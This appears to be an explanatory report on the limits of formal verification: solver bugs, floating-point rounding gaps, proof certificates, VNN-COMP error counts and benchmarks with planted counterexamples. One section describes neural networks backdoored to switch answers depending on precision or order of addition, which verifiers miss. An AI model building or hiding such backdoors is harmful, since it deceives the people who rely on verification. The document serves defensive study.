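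EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs apply to inputs under 64 megabytes. *Pre-QED* also notes that each fuzz test calls its library in only one way, so a proof can hold while the library has bugs that other programs would trigger.

Other developers are extending this work to more common hardware. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a machine-checked proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the type of processor in most servers. The proof covers the compiled program, so it does not depend on a correct compiler.

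For the hospital pump, a proof of this kind could show that the dose-checking code never crashes. Nobody has to write a specification for that, because "never crashes" means the same for every program. To prove that the code stops the drug whenever a patient takes fewer than 8 breaths a minute, someone first has to write that rule down.

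## When "unsat" is wrong or does not hold for the deployed system

An engineer can test a counterexample on the hospital pump's software, but an "unsat" answer provides no input to test. The solver may have a bug, or the constraints may not accurately describe the software that controls the pump.

A counterexample to a claim about a ReLU network is always short and quick to check, but a proof that no counterexample exists may have to be long. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) points out that if every true claim had a short proof, the complexity classes NP and coNP would be equal, and nobody knows whether they are.

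### Bugs in solvers

Philipp looked for wrong answers by comparing solvers with one another and with exhaustive searches. In one case, which involves Z3's theory of finite sets, the constraints require a set B to contain 0 and to have no members other than 0, 1, 2 and 3, and they require the union of B with itself to have four elements. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} satisfies them, but Z3 returned "unsat" with its default settings in every version Philipp tried, from 5.1.0 onwards.

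With a non-default option switched on, Z3 also wrongly returned "unsat" for a query about integer division. A solution had to be a whole number from −4 to 4 that does not give 0 when divided by 5 and then by 2. SMT-LIB rounds both quotients down here, so −1 is a solution because it gives −1 after each division.

Two bit-vector solvers, Boolector and Bitwuzla, misread `let`, which gives temporary names to values:

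```
(set-logic QF_BV)
(declare-const a (_ BitVec 8))
(assert (let ((a #x05) (b a)) (= b #x00)))
(check-sat)                                  ; should be sat: a = 0
```

The standard makes all the new names take effect at the same time, so b stands for the declared `a`, which can be 0. Boolector 3.2.4 used the new `a` instead, which gave b the value 5, and returned "unsat". Bitwuzla 0.9.1 had the same bug in scripts where the first value contained another `let`. The two solvers share developers, so a user who ran one to check the other could have received the same wrong answer from both.

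An engineer checking a stopping distance in linear arithmetic would not have met any of these bugs. Philipp reported three defects to Z3's maintainers on 18 November 2026, and they closed all three reports within three days, two of them with a fix. But earlier researchers had found dozens of soundness bugs in Z3, and a wrong "unsat" looks the same as a correct one. A user can lower the risk by avoiding new features and unusual options, and by also running the script through a solver with a separate code base. A stronger remedy is to have the solver produce a certificate, a record of its reasoning that a small separate program can check.

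### Rounding in the deployed network

Z3 uses exact fractions for linear arithmetic, but most networks run in 32-bit floating point. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) illustrates the difference with small sums. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0, because 2²⁴ + 1 rounds back to 2²⁴. In 64-bit arithmetic, it is 1. The order of operations also matters, since even with 64 bits, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ is 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 is 1.

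Rounding can break a requirement as simple as "a larger input never gives a smaller output". The activation function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), always increases over the real numbers. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, show that it does not always increase in 32-bit arithmetic. In SMT-LIB, the query could look like this, where `RNE` means rounding to the nearest number:

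```
(set-logic QF_FP)
(define-fun one () Float32 ((_ to_fp 8 24) RNE 1.0))
(define-fun soft ((x Float32)) Float32
  (fp.div RNE x (fp.add RNE (fp.abs x) one)))
(declare-const a Float32)
(declare-const b Float32)
(assert (fp.leq one a))
(assert (fp.leq a b))
(assert (fp.leq b ((_ to_fp 8 24) RNE 100.0)))
(assert (fp.lt (soft b) (soft a)))           ; larger input, smaller output
(check-sat)                                  ; sat, for instance a = 15.0
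```

The output is 0.9375 for a = 15 and about 0.93749994 for b = 15.00000286. Adding 1 to b gives a sum just above 16, where neighbouring 32-bit numbers lie twice as far apart as they do just below 16. The sum rounds up, and the larger denominator lowers the output. A pump could tolerate an error this small, but someone has to show that the errors stay small through a whole network.

Software verifiers can model every rounding step, so checking the running code directly would show whether an "unsat" result holds for the deployed system. Manino and colleagues tested eight verifiers on 912 neural-network code samples with known answers. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict for 11% of the samples and a wrong one for 3%. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time.

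It is cheaper to prove a slightly stricter requirement over the real numbers and bound the rounding error separately. If rounding can change the pump's rate by at most 0.01 millilitres an hour, a proof that the real-valued rate never exceeds 9.99 also covers the deployed network. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, develops this idea for image classifiers. An existing certifier calculates a number L that limits how fast the winning class can lose its lead as the image changes. It certifies that no change of size up to ε alters the answer if

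lead > L × ε

The certifier uses exact fractions and has been formally proved correct. Murray nevertheless found certified images that a network running in 32-bit arithmetic classified differently after a tiny change. For three ordinarily trained networks, this happened only with changes of about two millionths or less, and a search among the test images at the usual distances found no such cases.

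Murray then altered the networks by adding a constant of a million or more to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect at the output. Over the real numbers, these two changes almost exactly cancel. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near a million are 0.0625 apart, so signals of 0.30 and 0.32 would both be rounded to 0.3125. The altered network for handwritten digits still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000. At least 24 of those approvals were false. For two other altered networks, Murray found 204 and 370 false approvals.

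The new certifier adds a bound on the rounding error to the right-hand side of the inequality and rejects all of these cases. The extra term rules out few correct certificates, except on one set of colour images, where measuring the rounding error before deployment recovers most of them. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the certifier used in the experiments is a separate Python program with no proof of correctness.

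### Networks that behave differently once deployed

Someone who controls the weights can also hide a backdoor that depends on the hardware. Szász and colleagues put a neuron that computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ into a digit classifier and used its output to switch the network's answers. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit. Another version's answers depended on the order of additions. On a graphics processor with PyTorch, its accuracy was 0.11% when processing one image at a time and 98.11% when processing ten together.

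All ten configurations of the eight verifiers tested, including versions of β-CROWN, missed both the backdoor that depended on precision and the hardest of those that depended on order. Ordinary testing would probably have missed the hardest order-dependent backdoor too, because it did not activate in any of the eight software and hardware set-ups tried. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, a 2020 paper, had already found inputs for which rounding invalidated the answers of two verifiers.

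Exact arithmetic inside the verifier does not help, because a result that is correct for the real-valued network can still be wrong for the deployed one. Szász and colleagues suggest that bound propagation would be sound for the deployed network if it used the same precision and order of operations. This works only if the deployed system always adds numbers in the same order, and graphics processors often do not. Quantized networks avoid the problem, since integer addition gives the same sum in any order as long as nothing overflows.

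A hospital that trains its own model is at less risk from such tricks than one that downloads a model from a stranger. The second hospital should not rely on a proof over the real numbers for protection against a malicious supplier.

### From the model file to the running program

Translating a network between programs can also cause large differences. Cordeiro and colleagues describe the conversion of a network into an ONNX file as largely manual and unverified. Programs can also interpret the format differently, because its documentation defines convolution, a basic operation in image networks, in one sentence without a formula, and refers readers to libraries such as NumPy and PyTorch for some other operations. ONNX also does not fix the order of additions. A program that runs the file may merge layers to save time, or choose between several convolution algorithms while it runs.

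The usual symptom is that the verified file and the deployed program give different outputs for the same input. Developers can check for this by running both on many ordinary inputs and on every counterexample the verifier returns. The inputs should go through the deployed system's own preparation steps, such as resizing an image, because verification normally covers only what comes after them. These comparisons can reveal a wrong conversion but can't rule out a difference on some rare input.

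### Contradictory answers at VNN-COMP

When one verifier returns "sat" and another returns "unsat" for the same problem, the VNN-COMP organizers run the counterexample through the network to decide which result is correct. In earlier years, they accepted a counterexample even if it broke the specification by a small tolerance, to allow for rounding.

That rule could make both answers correct. The two-neuron network from earlier computes h₁ + h₂, which never exceeds 1 for inputs from 0 to 1. With an input tolerance of 0.0001, one verifier could submit x = 1.00005 as a counterexample, since the output there is 1.0001. Another could correctly prove that no violation exists, because 1.00005 is outside the permitted range.

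In 2026 a counterexample's input had to meet the specification exactly. Ladner and colleagues recomputed the output with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. If the output also violated the specification exactly, the counterexample counted as correct and refuted any "unsat" answer from another tool. If the output fell short of a violation by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received full points, but its answer could not count against another tool's. The organizers acknowledge that this leaves borderline cases unresolved, because ONNX Runtime also rounds its results.

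A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one cost 150. The organizers counted these errors in the regular track:

| Verifier | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

The count includes cases where a tool returned "sat" without a valid counterexample, so not all of these are false proofs. Agate's developer attributes the tool's poor results partly to a last-minute bug that corrupted the counterexamples Agate had found.

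A low error count is also weak evidence that a tool's proofs are right, because a false "unsat" comes to light only if another tool finds a counterexample or the designers built the problem with a known answer. SobolBox, for example, tries many inputs and returns "unsat" if the outputs it finds stay within the limits. Its developer calls this method unsound, yet it received credit for 204 "unsat" answers in the results, which list only two errors.

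Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built Vibecheck with Claude Code. It came second in both tracks of the competition, scoring 2,278.6 points in the regular track to α,β-CROWN's 2,344.0, and the table lists no errors for it. The organizers could run its 1,161 counterexamples without knowing anything about the code that found them. They had no such check for its 1,947 "unsat" answers, so trust in those answers depends on the code and on the fact that no other tool has refuted them. Ladner and colleagues name proofs for every "unsat" answer as a longer-term goal for the competition.

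### A proof that a small program can check

Philipp uses a formula with four clauses to show what a certificate for "unsat" looks like. With p and q as the variables, the whole proof needs two further steps:

| Step | Clause | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | p or q | given |
| 2 | p or not q | given |
| 3 | not p or q | given |
| 4 | not p or not q | given |
| 5 | p | if p were false, clause 1 would force q to be true, which breaks clause 2 |
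| 6 | contradiction | clause 5 makes p true, clause 3 then makes q true, which breaks clause 4 |

In the LRAT proof format, each step names the earlier clauses it needs, so the checker never has to search and can be short enough for someone to prove it correct. A checker that hasn't been proved correct can be as unreliable as a solver. The widely used checker drat-trim reads variable numbers with a leading zero in base eight, so it takes 010 for 8. Philipp got it to accept an invalid proof that a satisfiable formula was unsatisfiable.

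For linear arithmetic, the certificate is a list of multipliers called Farkas coefficients. Suppose a solver claims that the hospital pump can never reach 11 millilitres an hour for patients of up to 100 kilograms. The certificate gives one multiplier for each constraint:

| Constraint | Multiplier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| w ≤ 100 | 0.05 | 0.05w ≤ 5 |
| s ≤ 10 | 0.5 | 0.5s ≤ 5 |
| −0.05w − 0.5s ≤ −11 | 1 | −0.05w − 0.5s ≤ −11 |

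Adding the results gives 0 ≤ −1, which is impossible, so no patient can satisfy all three constraints. For constraints of the form Av ≤ b, where v lists the variables, *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives the general test for a list of multipliers λ:

λ ≥ 0,  λᵀA = 0,  λᵀb < 0

That is, no multiplier is negative, the variables cancel, and the right-hand sides add up to a negative number. Farkas' lemma guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever constraints of this form have no solution over the reals. Once a solver has found the multipliers, checking them takes only multiplication and addition.

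### Certificates for neural networks

A ReLU network also needs case splits, so its certificate is a tree. Each branching point splits one neuron into its active and inactive cases, and each end of the tree carries its own Farkas coefficients. For the two-neuron network and the violation y > 1, a tree with one split is enough:

1. If 2x − 1 is at least 0, then h₂ is 0 and y = 2x − 1. The violation requires 2x > 2, and doubling x ≤ 1 gives 2x ≤ 2.
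2. If 2x − 1 is negative, then h₁ is 0 and y = 1 − 2x. The violation requires −2x > 0, and doubling x ≥ 0 gives 2x ≥ 0.

*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* added such proof trees to Marabou. Marabou searches using floating-point arithmetic, which can cause it to return "unsat" incorrectly. When that happens, the coefficients at some leaf of the tree fail the test, and the user gets a warning.

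*Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that proof trees grow with the number of case splits and can become very large. A proof can also include bounds that the verifier deduced from the activation functions. In an example from *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025), two such bounds are enough to prove "unsat" without a case split.

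Marabou's original proof checker was itself a C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues replaced it with one written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in prover. They proved the new checker sound, including its use of Farkas' lemma. It is slower because it uses exact arithmetic.

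Developers can instead prove the verifier's own code correct. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (2026) does this for one component of a verifier called VeRAPAk. The proof uses Dafny, which relies on Z3, so a bug in Z3 could invalidate the proof.

### What Philipp's checkers certified

Philipp extended Z3 to write a certificate with each "unsat" answer. The certificates combine Farkas coefficients and other rules with steps like those in the four-clause proof. If Z3 cannot justify a step, it leaves a marked hole, and any proof that depends on the hole fails.

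The test queries came from Verus, a tool that turns claims about Rust programs into queries for Z3. Philipp's checkers certified all 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages, three of which were the checkers themselves. Two separately written checkers accepted the proofs for 3,710 queries. The other 16 involved bit-vectors and went through a different program, which translates them into SAT. Checking took about as long as Verus had needed to verify the packages.

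The success rate would probably be lower outside these packages, because Philipp designed the certificate format around them and the checkers accept only the part of SMT-LIB that Verus uses. The checkers might not accept a script for a ReLU network, even though they can check Farkas coefficients.

A certificate also has to be for the query that was posed. A new solver called Sundance ignores `push` and `pop`. Philipp gave it a script that requires a whole number x to be 1, withdraws that condition with `pop`, and then requires x to be 2. The right answer is "sat", but Sundance returned "unsat" with a valid proof that x cannot be both 1 and 2. Philipp's SMT checkers therefore read the original script and accept a proof only if every assumption in it is still in force at the query being checked.

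Users no longer have to trust Z3 for the certified queries, but Philipp lists other software they do have to trust: the proof assistant Isabelle, several compilers, the programs that read the input files and the code that prints the verdict. People also still have to review the specifications, which include about 2,500 lines of Isabelle.

The part of Verus that translates Rust programs is also on the list, and Philipp knows of three bugs in it. Each can make Verus accept a false claim about a program. Z3 answers the resulting query correctly and the certificate passes, because the mistake happened before the query reached the solver. An engineer who swaps two weights while encoding the pump's model would likewise get a valid certificate for a model that differs from the one in the pump.

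## What success on designed test cases shows

A certificate supports a single "unsat" answer, but developers usually support a whole tool with a score, such as the share of test cases it classified correctly. That score is an ordinary test result, even if every verdict behind it is a proof. If Z3 returns "unsat" for a function with a 32-bit input, and the encoding is right, the function meets its requirement for all 4.3 billion inputs, but a tool built on Z3 that gives the right verdict on 50 functions can still get the next one wrong.

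### A perfect score on 135 cases

Untila (2026), in *Emergent Formal Verification*, presents substrate-guard, a program that uses Z3 to check five kinds of output from AI systems. Untila tested it on 135 cases, some correct and some with bugs such as a swapped branch or a missing check. It classified all of them correctly. The last column shows the accuracy that each score would support, with 95% confidence, if the cases were a random sample:

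| Output | Cases, all correct | Lower bound on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 50 | 94.2% |
| Definitions of tools for agents | 18 | 84.7% |
| Shell commands | 20 | 86.1% |
| RISC-V assembly code | 21 | 86.7% |
| Steps in mathematical reasoning | 26 | 89.1% |
| All five | 135 | 97.8% |

A tool with accuracy p gets all n random cases right with probability pⁿ. The 95% lower confidence bound on its accuracy is the value of p that makes this probability 5%, which is 0.05^(1/n). Supporting an accuracy of at least 99% therefore takes 299 random cases without an error, and supporting 99.9% takes 2,995.

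The bound is even lower for the error that matters most, approving something unsafe, because only the unsafe cases test for it. If half of the 18 tool definitions were unsafe, correctly rejecting all nine would give a lower bound of only 71.7% on the detection rate.

Even these bounds do not apply to substrate-guard, because its test cases were not a random sample of what AI systems produce. Untila chose bugs that resemble common mistakes by language models. Designers can include only the bugs they think of, and a developer who sees a case fail will normally fix the tool, so a perfect score on one's own cases is expected. Untila acknowledges that the score does not guarantee the same accuracy on other inputs.

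The paper nevertheless compares its 100% with the 83% of Astrogator, the checker for server configuration programs. Astrogator's figure is the share of working programs it accepted from a set written by language models, so it is a better guide to how the tool would perform in use.

### What Z3 decides in substrate-guard

For shell commands, Z3 does very little. The program first searches the command's text for ten categories of dangerous pattern and sets a true/false variable for each. Z3 then checks that all ten are false, which an ordinary `if` statement could do. If a pattern matched `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it, but not the equivalent `rm -r -f`, Z3 would "prove" the second command safe. The score of 20 out of 20 therefore measures how well the patterns classify the test commands.

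The checker for tool definitions makes more use of the solver. It asks whether any permitted parameter could contain forbidden text, such as the database command "DROP TABLE", which deletes a table. Untila concludes that string parameters are "formally unverifiable", because Z3 can always construct a string with the forbidden text in it. This holds only if the tool accepts any string at all:

```
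(set-logic ALL)
(declare-const name String)                  ; the tool's parameter

(push 1)
(assert (str.contains name "DROP TABLE"))
(check-sat)                                  ; sat: any string is allowed
(pop 1)

(push 1)                                     ; 1 to 20 lowercase letters
(assert (str.in_re name ((_ re.loop 1 20) (re.range "a" "z"))))
(assert (str.contains name "DROP TABLE"))
(check-sat)                                  ; unsat
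(pop 1)
```

Untila recommends that developers replace free text with a fixed list of options where they need a safety guarantee, though the second query shows that a restricted format can be enough. The results of both queries also depend on which text is forbidden. Databases usually accept "drop table" in lowercase too, and an email that only mentions the command is harmless.

The checker for Python functions translates assignments and `if` statements into constraints, but it does not support loops, strings, lists or calls to outside code. It rightly reports these as unsupported instead of guessing, but most useful programs contain at least one of them. It also models Python's floating-point numbers as exact real numbers, so rounding could make a proof wrong when the function runs.

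The most convincing result concerns assembly code. Programmers sometimes compute the absolute value of a 32-bit number x without a branch. They create a number m that is 0 if x is positive or zero and −1 if x is negative, flip the bits of x if m is −1, and then subtract m. For −5, flipping the bits gives 4, and subtracting −1 gives 5. Z3 finds the exception:

```
(set-logic QF_BV)
(declare-const x (_ BitVec 32))
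(define-fun m () (_ BitVec 32) (bvashr x #x0000001f))
(define-fun absx () (_ BitVec 32) (bvsub (bvxor x m) m))
(assert (bvslt absx #x00000000))             ; result is negative

(check-sat)                                  ; sat: x = -2147483648
(assert (distinct x #x80000000))             ; exclude that value
(check-sat)                                  ; unsat
```

For the smallest 32-bit integer, −2,147,483,648, flipping the bits gives 2,147,483,647. Adding 1 overflows and returns the original negative number. The second answer proves that no other input gives a negative result, which no small set of tests could establish.

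Untila correctly writes that random testing cannot reliably catch this bug, and the same was true of the power-of-two trick. But a standard boundary test, which tries the smallest and largest values, would find it immediately. A modern computer could also try all 4.3 billion inputs quickly. The solver has a larger advantage for functions with two or more such inputs, which have too many combinations to try.

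The paper's title refers to a separate claim, that complex AI systems discover the need for formal verification by themselves. Untila's evidence is that an autonomous AI system proposed Z3 in eight products for six different purposes. Untila also notes that Z3 features prominently in the training data of the language models behind the system. That seems enough to explain the proposals, and it means that the eight were not independent discoveries.

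### Two hundred images and the next one

Proofs of local robustness have the same limit. For 139 of 200 test images in VNN-COMP's TinyImageNet benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved that no change within a small fixed bound alters a classifier's answer. Each proof covers infinitely many images, but they all look almost identical to the original test image. A new photograph will almost certainly differ from every test image by more than the bound, so none of the proofs will cover it.

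The 139 proofs do not reliably show how likely the verifier is to succeed on a new photograph either. Ladner and colleagues report that the designers filtered the images, so those left are probably harder than average. Kaulen's study of certified training used all 10,000 test images for each network. For the network with a proven share of 66.04%, the verifier would probably succeed on about 65% to 67% of new images from the same source. A different camera or different weather could change that share.

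Running the verifier on each new image as it arrives could prove only that the network's answer is stable. The answer could still be wrong, since new images have no labels to check it against.

### Questions that fall outside the box

For text, even the region around an example is hard to choose. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) describes the method behind safeNLP, the VNN-COMP benchmark for the medical and robot-question classifiers. The benchmark checks them on boxes drawn around variants of a sentence. For "Are you a robot?", the variants include typing errors ("Are you a robt?"), changed words and rephrasings by a language model, and each variant becomes a point with 30 coordinates. If the robot-question classifier misses an unusual phrasing, the chatbot could break the law in places that require it to disclose that it is not human.

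Someone might instead ask "Am I speaking with a person?", and this question may fall outside the box. Suppose the box contains 20 variants and the new phrasing comes from the same source. For any one coordinate, the new phrasing lies between the lowest and highest of the 20 with probability 19/21, or about 90%. To be in the box, it must do so for all 30 coordinates. If the coordinates vary independently, the probability of this is (19/21)³⁰, or about 5%. With 100 variants, it rises to 55%. Real coordinates are not fully independent, so the true probabilities are probably higher, but real users also phrase things in ways that the generator does not.

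The classifier may still label a phrasing outside the box correctly, but the proof does not guarantee it. Larger regions would include more phrasings, but Casadio and colleagues found that larger regions are harder to verify. A region can also include sentences with a different meaning. In one of their examples, the language model rephrased "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" The rephrasing does not ask whether the chatbot is human. If its point lies in the box, a successful proof guarantees that the classifier will wrongly treat it as asking that.

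The benchmark also checks only sentences that the classifiers should recognize. A medical filter that flagged every sentence as a medical question would satisfy every property the benchmark sets for it, just as a pump that never delivers a drug satisfies a dose limit. Besides the 418 properties that α,β-CROWN proved, the classifiers therefore need an ordinary test that measures how often they flag harmless sentences.

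### Cases with known answers

A benchmark with known answers can expose a false proof even if no other tool finds a counterexample. Edoardo Manino designed the VNN-COMP benchmark SAT ReLU for this purpose. Its networks encode 3-SAT formulas, of which 50 are satisfiable and 50 are not.

A second benchmark, SoundnessBench, contains networks with counterexamples that are hard to find. The table gives the 2026 results of the seven tools that decided at least one problem in each benchmark. As in the overall error count, an error can be a false proof or a "sat" answer without a valid counterexample.

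| Verifier | SAT ReLU: correct, of 100 | SAT ReLU: errors | SoundnessBench: proved, of 60 | SoundnessBench: counterexamples | SoundnessBench: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 100 | 0 | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 100 | 0 | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| NeuralSAT | 100 | 0 | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| CORA | 99 | 1 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 89 | 0 | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 65 | 14 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| n2v | 50 | 0 | 0 | 14 | 0 |

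These benchmarks make up less than 5% of the regular track, but they account for every error the organizers recorded in that track for α,β-CROWN, CORA and SuperSimple.

The networks in SAT ReLU have a single hidden layer of ReLU neurons, so it tests only the code that a tool runs on such networks. A perfect score does not show that the tool handles image networks or transformers correctly.

### Hidden counterexamples

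*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) introduced a way to plant counterexamples in more varied networks. Verifiers usually start with a quick attack that searches for a violation, and they attempt a proof only if the attack finds none. A planted counterexample therefore tests the proof step only if the attack misses it.

The researchers trained each network to misclassify certain planted inputs near the edge of the permitted region but correctly classify the other inputs that an attack tried. These goals conflict, because correcting the network on one attack can undo its training on earlier ones. The researchers therefore trained on the attacks from up to 300 recent rounds together. In two of the networks, the planted inputs were on average less than 0.001 away from inputs that the network classified correctly, while the permitted change was 0.2 or 0.5.

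The finished networks were then attacked much harder, with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each and a second collection of attacks. Across 26 networks, these attacks did not find 206 of the planted counterexamples. The benchmark also includes 260 ordinary problems, so developers cannot assume every property is false.

Three of the four verifiers they tested gave false proofs:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, when splitting on neurons, each "proved" all ten false properties in two networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces small blocks of values by their averages.
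- The 2023 version of Marabou "proved" 29 of 30 false properties in three networks, two of which were vision transformers. The 2024 version gave no false proofs, but it did not support vision transformers.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT failed for the same reason. Both use a library called auto_LiRPA to compute bounds, and it calculated them as if the distance between neighbouring blocks always equalled the width of a block. In these networks the two differed, so the bounds were wrong. A user who ran NeuralSAT to check α,β-CROWN would have got the same false proof twice. The library's developers have since fixed the bug. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in its connection to the commercial solver Gurobi, but the exact cause remains unknown.

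The bug also made α,β-CROWN look better than it was. When splitting on neurons, α,β-CROWN reported proofs for 75% of the ordinary problems for networks with average pooling, a higher share than for any other type of network, and this would have looked like a strength without the planted counterexamples.

Such a result can be mistaken for a success in VNN-COMP's vision transformer benchmark, which contains almost no problems with known counterexamples. In 2023, Marabou reported a proof for every problem in it, but Zhou and colleagues report that these results were later found to be unsound. In 2026, ACT also reported a proof for every problem. Its developers did not enter it in SoundnessBench, so ACT has not undergone the test that showed Marabou's proofs to be unsound.

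A problem with a planted counterexample tests a verifier's proofs only if the verifier fails to find a counterexample. In the original study, the tools found few of the planted inputs, but in 2026 α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 45 of the 60 problems and so answered those correctly without needing a proof. Zhou and colleagues recommend retraining the networks as attacks improve.

Developers also should not know the answers. Kaulen and colleagues stated in the 2025 report that every SoundnessBench problem that year had a counterexample, so a developer could have avoided all false proofs by never answering "unsat". The 2026 description omits this statement, and five tools each proved 14 of the problems. The α,β-CROWN team proposed both versions, so the benchmark would be more convincing if someone outside the competition planted the counterexamples.

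### Planted faults and other people's cases

A test for verifiers should itself be tested to show which bugs it would detect. Zhou and colleagues deliberately introduced bugs into α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and ran them on four of the networks, much as the VERIMED study planted faults in requirements for a dialysis machine. When they narrowed the computed ranges, the first false proof appeared only once the ranges were 26% to 50% too narrow, depending on the network and the tool. They also made the verifiers skip random cases in branch and bound, and the first false proof appeared once they skipped 38% to 45% of the cases.

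Zhou and colleagues present this as evidence that the benchmark works, and the benchmark does detect large faults. But a verifier that skipped a third of its cases would have passed on these four networks, so passing is only weak evidence that a verifier has no smaller bugs.

The most useful next test for a tool like substrate-guard would use commands and functions chosen at random from the logs of real agents. People who had not seen the tool's patterns could label them, and the confidence bounds would then apply to outputs from the same source. The developer would also have to report every input that the tool could not handle. Suppose 700 of 1,000 functions contain loops, strings or other unsupported code, and the tool classifies the remaining 300 correctly. Its accuracy on supported functions is 100%, but it gives no verdict on 70% of the sample, which someone still has to check.
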